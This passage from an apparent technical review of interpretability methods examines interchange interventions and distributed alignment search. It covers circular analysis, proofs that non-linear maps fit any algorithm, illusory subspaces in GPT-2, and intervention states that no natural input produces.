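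When a classifier used this rule to select new inputs, 81 percent of pairs succeeded in both directions and IIA was 90 percent. When a classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder instead, 97 percent of pairs succeeded and IIA was 98 percent. Using fewer positions makes the test slightly easier, because the base and source more often share a position, and the answer should then stay the same. But if questions are spread evenly over four positions, this happens in only about a quarter of swaps, which cannot explain scores this high.

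### Groups in which nothing should change

A third experiment shows how sorting can mislead. Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to learn a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B for a city's language. Its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3 percent. Sorting the inputs produced a group of mostly English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98 percent. They concluded that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

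The high scores do not even show that the subspace carries information about the language. If people speak Spanish in both the base city and the source city, the answer should remain "Spanish" after the swap. A swap that did nothing would succeed on all such pairs and fail whenever the languages differed, so it would produce the same groups. The classifier predicted a new city's group with 90 percent accuracy, but this shows only that the model's activations contain information about the language somewhere.

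### Sorting after seeing the results

Sorting inputs by how well an algorithm fits them, and then reporting its fit within each group, uses the same results twice. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". With enough inputs, even an algorithm unrelated to the network will fit some group of them perfectly.

In their 2020 study of BERT, Geiger and colleagues found sets of examples in which every pair succeeded. The largest had 98 examples, and others had 63, 47 and 37, all far too large to result from chance. If a coin toss had decided whether each pair of the study's 2,678 examples succeeded, one would expect several hundred such sets of 17 examples. For sets of more than 20, they calculated that the expected number is below 10⁻⁸.

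But real swaps do not fail at random. The variable in that study, the relation between two words, had only two values, so swaps that had no effect would still produce two very large sets, one for each relation. Geiger and colleagues therefore accepted only sets that contained both relations, so that some swaps had to change the answer. The largest set contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, which suggests that its examples form a coherent class and were not grouped by chance. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues also ran their search on a BERT that they had not trained on the task, to check how large a set the search would find without that training.

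Testing on new inputs is a more direct check. A researcher can write down the rule for membership, apply it to inputs that weren't used in the sorting, and only then run the swaps, as Li and colleagues did for the ten statements. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted their weights on 70 percent of the combinations of positions and tested the model on others. Pîslar and colleagues construct groups that are lists of inputs and need not follow any rule, so someone would have to find one before making this check.

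Researchers who find a weakness often want to sample more inputs like the ones that failed, but this lowers the measured IIA. Suppose one type of swap always fails, all others succeed, and the failing type makes up 10 percent of the intended test, so the true IIA is 90 percent. If a researcher draws 70 percent of the sample from the intended test and 30 percent from the failing type, 37 percent of the swaps will fail. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each swap by how common its type is in the intended test relative to the sample. Each failure then has a weight of 0.10/0.37, or about 0.27, which brings the estimated failure rate back to 10 percent. The researcher must specify the intended test beforehand, which also prevents them from later redefining it as the inputs on which the algorithm did well.

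Even an exact fit on a clearly defined set of inputs can identify the wrong cause. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes a model that copies its first input to the output and ignores the second. If the two inputs are always equal, an algorithm that copies the second input passes every test, including interventions on the intermediate step. That algorithm fails when the inputs are 1 and 0. A commenter suggested that the explanation should include the condition that the inputs are equal. The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation good.

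The logic task has the same ambiguity. Whenever o₄ is false, o₃ and the answer are equal, so swaps within that group cannot show which of the two the direction carries. The failed swaps between groups resolve the ambiguity.

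## Why unrestricted maps make any algorithm fit any network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally looks for a rotation of the activations, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible map into new coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, such maps can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. Every interchange intervention then succeeds, whatever the network does internally.

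### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs five assumptions:

1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network clearly prefer it.
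4. The algorithm fits the order of the layers. Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The second assumption fails if a layer gives two inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets this assumption. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models, because a model with far more tokens than dimensions may have tokens that it can never rank first, but they cite evidence that this is rarely a problem in practice.

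### A lookup table for four inputs

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in the two-unit network that outputs "true" when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. An unusual algorithm for the same task uses a variable E, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are equal, and outputs "true" when E and x₁ are both 1. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. If E comes from a source input, the output should be "true" when the source's two numbers are equal and the base's x₁ is 1.

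No linear swap can match this algorithm. On the base input (1, 1), the network's final sum is 0.08, and a positive sum means "true". The sources (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have E = 0, so each swap must lower the sum by at least 0.08 to produce "false". The source (0, 0) differs from the base in both numbers, and the effects of a linear swap add up in this network, so that swap would lower the sum by at least 0.16 and produce "false". But the algorithm predicts "true", because 0 and 0 are equal.

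A non-linear map can match the algorithm perfectly. One can build it in three steps:

1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Give the hidden state of input n the new coordinates (n, n). The first coordinate holds E, and the second is spare.
2. List the pairs that swaps can create. Copying the first coordinate from source 1 into base 2 gives (1, 2), which no input produces by itself. There are 12 such pairs.
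3. For each pair, work out the algorithm's answer and choose an unused hidden state from which the network gives that answer. Let the map convert the pair back into that state.

If h₂ is 0, the final sum is h₁ − 1.8, so the state (10, 0) leads to "true" and (−10, 0) leads to "false". The table gives one possible set of choices.

| Base | Source 0, 0 | Source 1, 0 | Source 0, 1 | Source 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
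| 0, 0 | unchanged, false | (−10, 0), false | (−11, 0), false | (−12, 0), false |
| 1, 0 | (10, 0), true | unchanged, false | (−13, 0), false | (11, 0), true |
| 0, 1 | (−14, 0), false | (−15, 0), false | unchanged, false | (−16, 0), false |
| 1, 1 | (12, 0), true | (−17, 0), false | (−18, 0), false | unchanged, true |

The complete map exchanges each of these 16 hidden states with its pair of numbers and leaves every other point in the plane unchanged. It is therefore invertible, and all 16 swaps agree with the algorithm. But whoever filled in the table had already compared x₁ with x₂, and the network contributed only its last step, which turns a positive sum into "true". Changing the table's entries would be enough to match a different algorithm for the task.

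The example also shows why the assumptions matter. If two inputs had the same hidden state, they would have the same number, and the table could not distinguish them. If no hidden state led to "true", no hidden state could fill the three "true" cells off the diagonal. On the diagonal, the source and the base are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the network's own answer must already be right.

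The full proof extends this to an infinite list of inputs. The combinations that swaps create still form a list, whereas the states that lead to a given answer fill a continuous region, so there are always enough unused states. When the algorithm's variables are in several layers, the proof handles the layers in order. The spare coordinates preserve the information about earlier variables, so the map for a later layer can account for earlier swaps.

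### An older argument about physical objects

Philosophers call this kind of result a triviality argument. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the view that a physical system implements a computation whenever someone can map its states onto the computation's states in the right order, because almost any object would then implement almost any computation. In response, David Chalmers developed his requirement that a system mirror a computation's causal structure part by part. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues described the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument, because its maps satisfy causal requirements of this kind. In the lookup table, for example, every swap has exactly the effect it would have in the algorithm.

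### Training non-linear maps

Even if a suitable map exists, gradient descent may not find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible residual network. This network splits the activations into two halves, adds to the first half an amount computed from the second, and then adds to the second an amount computed from the updated first. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original activations, so the map is invertible however complex the functions that compute the amounts. Adding layers or widening them makes the map more flexible.

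They first repeated the experiment on hierarchical equality, the task of comparing two pairs of objects. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones. When the map was a rotation, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell between layers 1 and 3, as it had in 2023, apparently because the network merges the two comparisons into an answer. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was close to 100 percent at all three layers.

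Measurements of the activations suggest how this could happen. At layer 3, the closest states that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart. The activations therefore still contained information about the results of the two comparisons, and a flexible map could use it to separate the comparisons even if the rest of the network needed only the final answer.

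One of the three algorithms, "first object", did not fit with any type of map. It stores no comparison, and its IIA stayed around 50 percent, which is chance. Maps for the other two algorithms reached nearly perfect scores on new swaps. Geiger and colleagues write in their 2025 discussion that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees, but of these three algorithms, that is true only of "first object".

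The failure also seems to come from the map being too small rather than from anything in the network that rules out the algorithm. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map for "first object" on 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99 percent of them. With 1.28 million examples, it never fitted more than 55 percent. They conclude that the reversible network used as the map probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated function. States that agree on both comparisons lie very close together, so it is hard to recover which objects produced them.

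### Two algorithms with a known answer

In most experiments, nobody knows which algorithm the network really uses. Sutter and colleagues therefore also built networks for which they did know. The task has three pairs of objects. Let a, b and c be true when the first, second and third pairs match. Two algorithms always give the same answer:

- "And-Or-And" computes "a and b" and "b and c", and answers yes if either is true.
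- "And-Or" computes b and "a or c", and answers yes if both are true.

The researchers trained one network on swaps so that it would store the two variables of And-Or-And in separate groups of neurons in its second layer. They then froze the network and searched for both algorithms. With rotations as the maps, And-Or-And fitted perfectly from that layer on, while And-Or scored about 75 percent. In a second network, trained to use And-Or, And-Or fitted perfectly and And-Or-And scored about 65 percent. The right algorithm therefore fitted better in both networks. With reversible networks as the maps, the difference almost disappeared in the first network, and both algorithms fitted perfectly in the second.

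This experiment is better evidence against flexible maps than the high scores on hierarchical equality, because here a high score for the other algorithm is known to be misleading. It is weaker evidence for rotations, because the training had placed each variable in its own neurons, which is the easiest case for a linear map. The experiment does not test whether rotations would also find the right algorithm in a network that stored its variables non-linearly.

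### Networks that have learned nothing

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover untrained networks. Researchers can still try to fit maps to these networks, but a high score cannot reflect a learned algorithm.

In the 2023 control experiment, rotations raised the IIA of random networks above chance only when the hidden layer was very wide. Geiger and colleagues took this as confirmation that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". This conclusion depends on the type of map. Sutter and colleagues used their most complex reversible network as the map and got an IIA of over 80 percent from a random network with 16 units per layer, in the best of five runs. Either a wider network or a more flexible map can therefore allow a search to find false matches.

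The results for language models were more extreme. A typical prompt introduced two friends, first Juana and then Kristi, who had found a mango, and ended with "Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's only variable is whether the giver was named first. Replacing its value with the value from a source sentence in which the first person named is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi".

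Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, swapping half of the dimensions at the middle layer. Using reversible networks as maps, they reached an IIA of 100 percent on randomly initialized models of every size. This is easier than it sounds because the only possible answers are the two names in the prompt. The test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When the names were also new, the map failed on a randomly initialized model.

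The two smallest models had not learned the task by the end of training, but the researchers could still match the algorithm to them, though less accurately than before training. They suggest that training had compressed these models' activations into fewer directions, making the necessary information harder to reach. Even with flexible maps, the researchers found no good match in one of five separately trained versions of the largest model, although that version had learned the task. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

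Pythia includes copies of each model from different stages of training, so the researchers could also track how the fit changed over time. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000.

| Map | IIA during the model's training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every stage, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
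| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only as training advanced |
| Rotation | Close to perfect only after full training |

The rotation's scores tracked the model's own performance most closely, as they should if the method detects a learned algorithm. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that the model represents the variable linearly, but that they cannot formally justify the inference. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the rotation may have learned part of the task itself.

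### Keeping to linear maps

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. One reason is that a unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the activations, so it can extract a value that lies along a direction in a single step. Neuroscientists use a similar argument when they fit linear models to brain recordings. A linear map also leaves less room for the researcher to add computation that the network doesn't do. In the two-unit network, a rotation has only one adjustable number, its angle, and no angle can make the network appear to compare x₁ with x₂.

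Geiger and colleagues list many studies that used linear methods to find variables, in tasks from arithmetic to game playing. They know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. But this is partly because of the methods used, since researchers who search only with linear maps cannot find a variable that requires a non-linear one.

The clearest counterexamples are the "onion" representations that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks, where direction encodes a symbol and size encodes its position. As a simplified example, suppose the symbol A has the direction (1, 0), B has the direction (0, 1), and the three positions have the sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then gives the state

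1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.10)

Changing the first symbol to B moves the state by (−1, 1), and changing the third moves it by (−0.01, 0.01), which is the same direction. A linear swap that copies the third symbol from a source therefore copies the first symbol as well. A map that reads decimal digits can separate them, because the digits 1, 0, 1 in the first coordinate mark the positions that contain A. Reading digits is non-linear, so a rule that permits only linear maps would miss this information even though the network really stores it this way.

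It is less clear how much this matters for large models. Some of their features need several dimensions, such as the circles on which language models represent months, but a linear map can isolate the plane that contains a circle.

Requiring linear maps is also not strict enough in some cases, as the wide random networks showed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a representation, which allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Such a map cannot amplify a very faint signal until it looks like a variable. But this restriction may also exclude faint signals that are real, such as the third symbol in the onion example.

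### Which changes of coordinates are safe

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove which invertible maps preserve a correct description of a network whose coordinates come in blocks, with one concept per block. Any invertible map within a block preserves the description, however non-linear the map is. Moving coordinates to new positions also preserves it if the match between blocks and concepts moves with them. Every other invertible map breaks at least one description that uses the blocks, although it may leave a particular one intact.

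Their example has two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, each its own block. The map keeps y₂ = x₂ but replaces x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ. Setting x₁ to 0 in the new coordinates requires copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, which is not an ordinary intervention because it does not set y₁ to a constant. Recovering x₁ also takes both new coordinates, so the two concepts no longer occupy separate coordinates.

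On this view, the danger comes from mixing blocks rather than from non-linearity itself. The lookup table mixes all the blocks, since each new coordinate depends on the whole hidden state. But the theorem of Zaghw and colleagues applies to blocks that have already been chosen. If each neuron in the two-unit network counts as a block, the 20-degree rotation that separates x₁ from x₂ also mixes blocks and fails the test. Researchers therefore still need some other reason to choose one set of starting coordinates over another.

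### Weighing accuracy against complexity

Researchers who used probes had a similar argument several years earlier. A sufficiently complex probe can predict a concept by memorizing examples, so high accuracy might come from the probe and not from the network. Sutter and colleagues describe several proposals from that debate:

- Hewitt and Liang tested how well a probe could memorize arbitrary labels. CausalGym's control tasks apply this idea to DAS.
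- Pimentel and colleagues measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, instead of reporting accuracy alone.
- Voita and Titov used description length, which counts the information needed to convey the labels with the probe's help. A complicated probe has to save more information than it costs.

In the toy example, such a measure could distinguish the rotation from the lookup table. The rotation needs only one angle to handle all 16 swaps, while the table needs an entry for each of the 12 pairs of different inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the table would need 999,000 entries, but a two-dimensional rotation would still need only one angle. The map for "first object" may work like such a table, since it fitted 1,000 examples and failed on 1.28 million.

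However, these proposals did not settle the debate about probes, and here too nobody has a principled way to decide how large a gain in IIA justifies adding a layer to the map. A complexity penalty could also count against a correct description if the network's own encoding is complex, as in onion representations.

Comparing networks partly avoids the problem of deciding how much complexity to allow in a map. In the largest Pythia model, the map complexity needed for a perfect score fell as training advanced, which indicates that training made the variable easier to find. But if a map scores equally well on a trained network and a random one, its score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

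### Accepting a minimal notion of implementation

Geiger and colleagues instead accept the theorem's consequence. They keep their minimal notion of implementation, under which a network implements an algorithm if it can be controlled in the algorithm's terms, and they suggest reading the proof as a recipe for building such controls.

The control is real, but in the lookup table it is trivial, because whoever builds the table has to work out the algorithm's answer to every swap beforehand and could get the same answers by inserting the chosen states directly. Once someone has set the rotation's angle, by contrast, the network itself produces the right answer to all 16 swaps, though it could have gotten some wrong.

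Geiger and colleagues require more of an explanation than of an implementation, mainly that it should help predict what the network does on untested inputs. They expect this requirement to favour maps that match how the network works, and they think the right restrictions may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Sutter and colleagues also advise researchers to decide case by case, using linear maps where they have reason to believe the features are linear.

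The two groups thus disagree more about the meaning of "implement" than about the evidence. The minimal notion keeps a single definition for all systems, but if every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, reporting that a network implements one of them adds almost no information. The informative findings are how simple a map was enough and whether the same kind of map failed for rival algorithms and for untrained networks.

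## Swaps that activate pathways the network does not normally use

Allowing only linear maps rules out lookup tables, but a swap along a single direction can still succeed for the wrong reason. It can take information from a part of the network that does not affect the output and use it to change another part that does affect the output but normally stays constant. The output then matches the algorithm's prediction, although the network never produces its answers this way on ordinary inputs.

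### A network with three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem using a network that outputs its input, x. Its three hidden units, a, b and c, have the values x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1.

- Unit a varies with the input but has no effect on the output.
- Unit b would affect the output, but it is zero on every input.
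- Unit c carries x to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The table shows the result of several swaps.

| What the swap copies | a, b, c after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| a | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| b | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both a and b | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The diagonal between a and b | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The diagonal is the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source is 2.83 further along it than the base, so the swap adds 2 to both a and b. The change in a doesn't affect the output, but b has a weight of 2, so the output rises by 4, from 1 to 5. For any base x and source x′, the hidden state becomes ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′.

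Swapping along the diagonal would therefore give perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), even though it never changes c, the only unit that normally carries the number. Makelov and colleagues call a's direction causally disconnected and b's direction dormant. Swapping along a direction at angle α to the a axis changes b by (x′ − x) sin α cos α. This change is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect will mix the two units equally.

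Copying all of a and b has no effect, because this sets b to its source value, which is zero. Swapping along a single direction can therefore change the output even when swapping the larger space that contains it does not.

### Name prediction in GPT-2

If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something to someone, GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the recipient. Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced how it does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. Wang and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads, contributes little.

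Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a single direction that represents the repeated name's position. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the 3,072 hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP. The MLP's output has only 768 numbers, so its output weights map at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions to zero. Any direction among the hidden neurons can be split into a part that the weights map to zero and a part that affects the output.

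Every test swap was meant to make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. At 100 percent the model has no preference left on average, and above 100 percent it prefers the wrong name. IIA is the share of swaps after which the model predicted the wrong name.

| Swap | Fall in preference (percent) | IIA (percent) |
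|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 47 | 4 |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 14 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 124 | 55 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 141 | 75 |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 128 | 63 |

The MLP results resemble the three-unit example. Copying along one direction weakened the preference by almost half, while copying the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect depended on the part that the output weights map to zero. That part and the rest of the direction had similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix expected from the example. The test sentences used new names and a new template, so DAS had not just memorized its training examples. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP had the same problem.

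Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted part of the learned direction as ignored if the three main heads that copy names do not use it to compute where they attend. Removing this part made little difference. The learned direction was also similar to the one that most affects these heads' attention. Only the four heads that write the position signal wrote different values along the learned direction for the two name orders.

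Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on the hidden neurons of an MLP with random weights. They added the change that each swap caused in this MLP's output to the output of the trained MLP. The effect was stronger than with the direction found in the trained MLP itself. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so DAS can find a working direction simply because the MLP is between the heads that write the signal and those that read it.

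### Why the problem may be common, and where to search instead

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions whenever one component writes a feature to the residual stream and a later one reads it. Each MLP in between also reads the residual stream, so its hidden neurons usually contain the feature even if the MLP doesn't use it. Its output weights can typically write along any direction in the residual stream, so activating some combination of its hidden neurons would write the feature. DAS can combine the direction that contains the feature with the one that would write it. It would be surprising if every such MLP took part in the computation, so at least some of the directions DAS finds are probably misleading.

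They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL's knowledge of facts. Swapping an MLP's activation along a single direction could make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The effect disappeared when they left out the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, and copying the MLP's whole activation had a negligible effect. They also proved that, for any such swap, some small edit to the MLP's output weights would change its output at that token in the same way. This may explain why other researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

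They recommend running DAS at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and checking more than the final output. Every component at a given token position adds its output to the residual stream, so a feature that an earlier component has written there cannot bypass a swap at that point, but it can bypass a swap inside an MLP.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They regard the effects as facts about distributed representations that a good method should be able to discover. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the paper they are answering (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

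#### The test that removes the ignored part

Wu and colleagues argue that this test would also reject unit c in the three-unit network. The output depends only on activity along the output weights' direction, (0, 2, 1). Unit c's direction is (0, 0, 1), and its component along (0, 2, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). According to the reply, a swap along this component has only 20 percent of the original effect. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

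However, this calculation uses a direction shorter than one, while swaps normally use directions of length one. After rescaling, the same swap gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so c passes the test. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but rescaling removes the objection. The diagonal between a and b also passes after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The example is therefore too small to settle whether the test works. In GPT-2's MLP, the output can depend on up to 768 directions, and the learned direction lost most of its effect.

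#### The choice of coordinates

The reply's more general argument is that a network can have several correct descriptions. The calculation x − x + x, for example, copies x in two ways. An appendix by Makelov and colleagues makes a similar point by rotating the coordinates of the three-unit network:

| New coordinate | Value | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal between a and b | 0.71x | 1.41 |
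| Second direction | −1.22x | 0 |
| Third direction | 0 | 1.73 |

The diagonal now carries the number to the output, the second direction varies without any effect, and the third is always zero. In this small network, the choice of coordinates is the only reason to prefer c to the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues respond that the equivalent rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with activations elsewhere, such as the residual stream. They consider this unnatural because research has found that attention heads and MLPs have different functions.

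Alternatively, the MLP may really contain the name's position, in two parts that cancel each other out. An appendix to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example with four hidden numbers, in which the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄. The first two numbers are always equal, so they normally cancel. On the base (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and on the source (3, 3, −1, −1) it is −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, as if the swap had copied the source's answer. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common in trained networks.

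#### How strong the evidence is

Wu and colleagues also dispute the measurements. They regard an IIA of 4 percent as finding nothing, and point out that a large percentage fall in log-odds can be trivial. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, the log-odds fall by half but the answer does not change. In the experiment, though, the model started with odds of roughly 27 to 1 in favour of the right name, so a 47 percent fall in log-odds leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Several heads jointly produce the position signal, so a shift of this size from one component is substantial even if it rarely changes the answer.

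Their criticism of the experiment on facts is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to produce one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model stores facts in general. The conference version acknowledges that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

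When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they got an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. Both sides therefore agree on where the position signal is, but they disagree about what to conclude when a direction in the MLP changes the output. Such a direction gives researchers some control over the model. But the success with random weights makes it poor evidence that the MLP represents the name's position on ordinary inputs, which is what a claim about a feature normally means. Here, IIA alone would have led researchers to reject the direction. The risk of wrongly accepting one is greater when they use more sensitive measures or test on their training examples.

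### States that no input produces

In the three-unit network, the swap along the diagonal sets b to 2, although b is always zero on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations*, by Grant, Han, Tartaglini and Potts, examines how often interventions create such states and when this matters.

The simplest example is a network with two activations, whose natural states for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, the source is at (r, 0) and the base at (0, r), both on the circle's edge. Copying the first activation from the source into the base gives (r, r), which is √2 × r, or about 1.41r, from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

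The researchers prove that swapping individual coordinates between natural states always produces another natural state only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is also a natural state. For this to hold when the natural states fill a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, the region must be a box aligned with the axes.

This also explains why swapping r₁ in the two-unit network always works, while swapping h₁ can fail. Every combination of the natural values of r₁ and r₂ is a natural state, but this is not true of h₁ and h₂. The one swap of h₁ that failed produced (0.60, 0.94), which is not the hidden state for any input.

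Grant, Han and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by applying three interventions to language models: adding a difference of class means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. They compared altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between comparable sets of natural states. The methods' conclusions may still be right, because some unnatural states are harmless.

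### When unnatural states are harmless

Changing a state along a direction that later layers do not use cannot affect the output. Swapping c in the three-unit network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces because a and c are normally equal. But the output weight on a is zero, so the mismatch does not affect the output.

The same can happen when later layers use only a number's sign. Suppose a variable is "low" or "high", and a separate number is 1 when the variable is low and 3 when it is high. Copying a 1 into a "high" state creates a new combination but leaves the output unchanged, because 1 and 3 are both positive.

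Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being made. A change may leave the final output the same but still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about how that layer works.

### A unit that is silent on every natural input

Grant, Han and colleagues built a small circuit in which an intervention produces the intended answer through a unit that is otherwise always off. They used a mean-difference patch rather than DAS, adding the difference between the average states of two classes, A and B, to states from class B.

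The circuit takes four numbers, p, q, r and s, and has three ReLU units, which turn negative sums into zero:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75p + 0.25q + 0.5s − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(q − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(p + q − r − s)

The score is the sum of the three units, and the circuit answers "A" if the score is above zero. Each class has two natural states, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the patch adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

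| State | p, q, r, s | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, after the patch | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, after the patch | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

In both cases, the patch changes the answer to "A". In case 1 it does so only through u₃, which is zero in all four natural states. In case 2 it does so through u₁, which the circuit also uses for one of the natural A states. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both as successes.

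As a check, the researchers move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The answer changes back, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural state. This does not prove that the patch used a hidden pathway, because the answer also changes back in case 2, where u₃ was never active. In both cases, the patched state moves to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of zero. Checking which units became active distinguishes the two cases.

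An unnatural state can also change how the network behaves in untested situations. Grant, Han and colleagues extend the circuit with a third answer, "C", and a number that represents the context. With natural states, the circuit answers "C" only when the context number is above 1.25. After the patch in case 1, this threshold drops to 0.75. If all the tests use a context of 0.5, the patch seems to work perfectly, but at a context of 1 the circuit answers "C" instead of "A". They therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far the altered states depart from natural ones, not counting directions that later layers ignore.

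### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

To reduce these departures, the researchers added a second term, the counterfactual latent loss, to the loss that DAS minimizes. It compares each swapped state with natural states that already have the variable values the swap is supposed to produce. If the swap should make the first variable true and leave the second false, for example, the target is the average state over inputs for which this is the case. The total loss is:

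L = L_DAS + ε × [½‖h_new − h_nat‖² − ½cos(h_new, h_nat)]

- L_DAS is the ordinary loss, based on the network's output.
- h_new is the swapped state.
- h_nat is the average of the matching natural states.
- cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
- ε is the weight given to the added term.

In the two-unit network, take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Both variables should be true after the swap, and the natural state for those values is (0.60, 1.28). Swapping h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which is 0.34 away, while swapping along the 20-degree direction gives exactly the natural state. Nearby directions also have perfect IIA, but only the 20-degree direction reduces the distance to zero for all pairs, so the added term can distinguish between subspaces that IIA cannot.

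Grant, Han and colleagues tried this with Boundless DAS on Alpaca, which had to check whether a price was between two amounts. They generated a matching prompt for each swap because few of the existing prompts had the required combinations of values. With small values of ε, the swapped states moved closer to natural ones, and IIA stayed about the same or may have risen slightly. So at least some of the original divergence was unnecessary for controlling the model's answers.

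Another version applies the loss only within the subspaces that represent variables and ignores the network's output during training. The test network was a small classifier of artificial states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions. Along the meaningful dimensions, the earth mover's distance was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and IIA was above 99 percent for both. In the same setting, subspaces trained with the new loss also transferred better to new classes.

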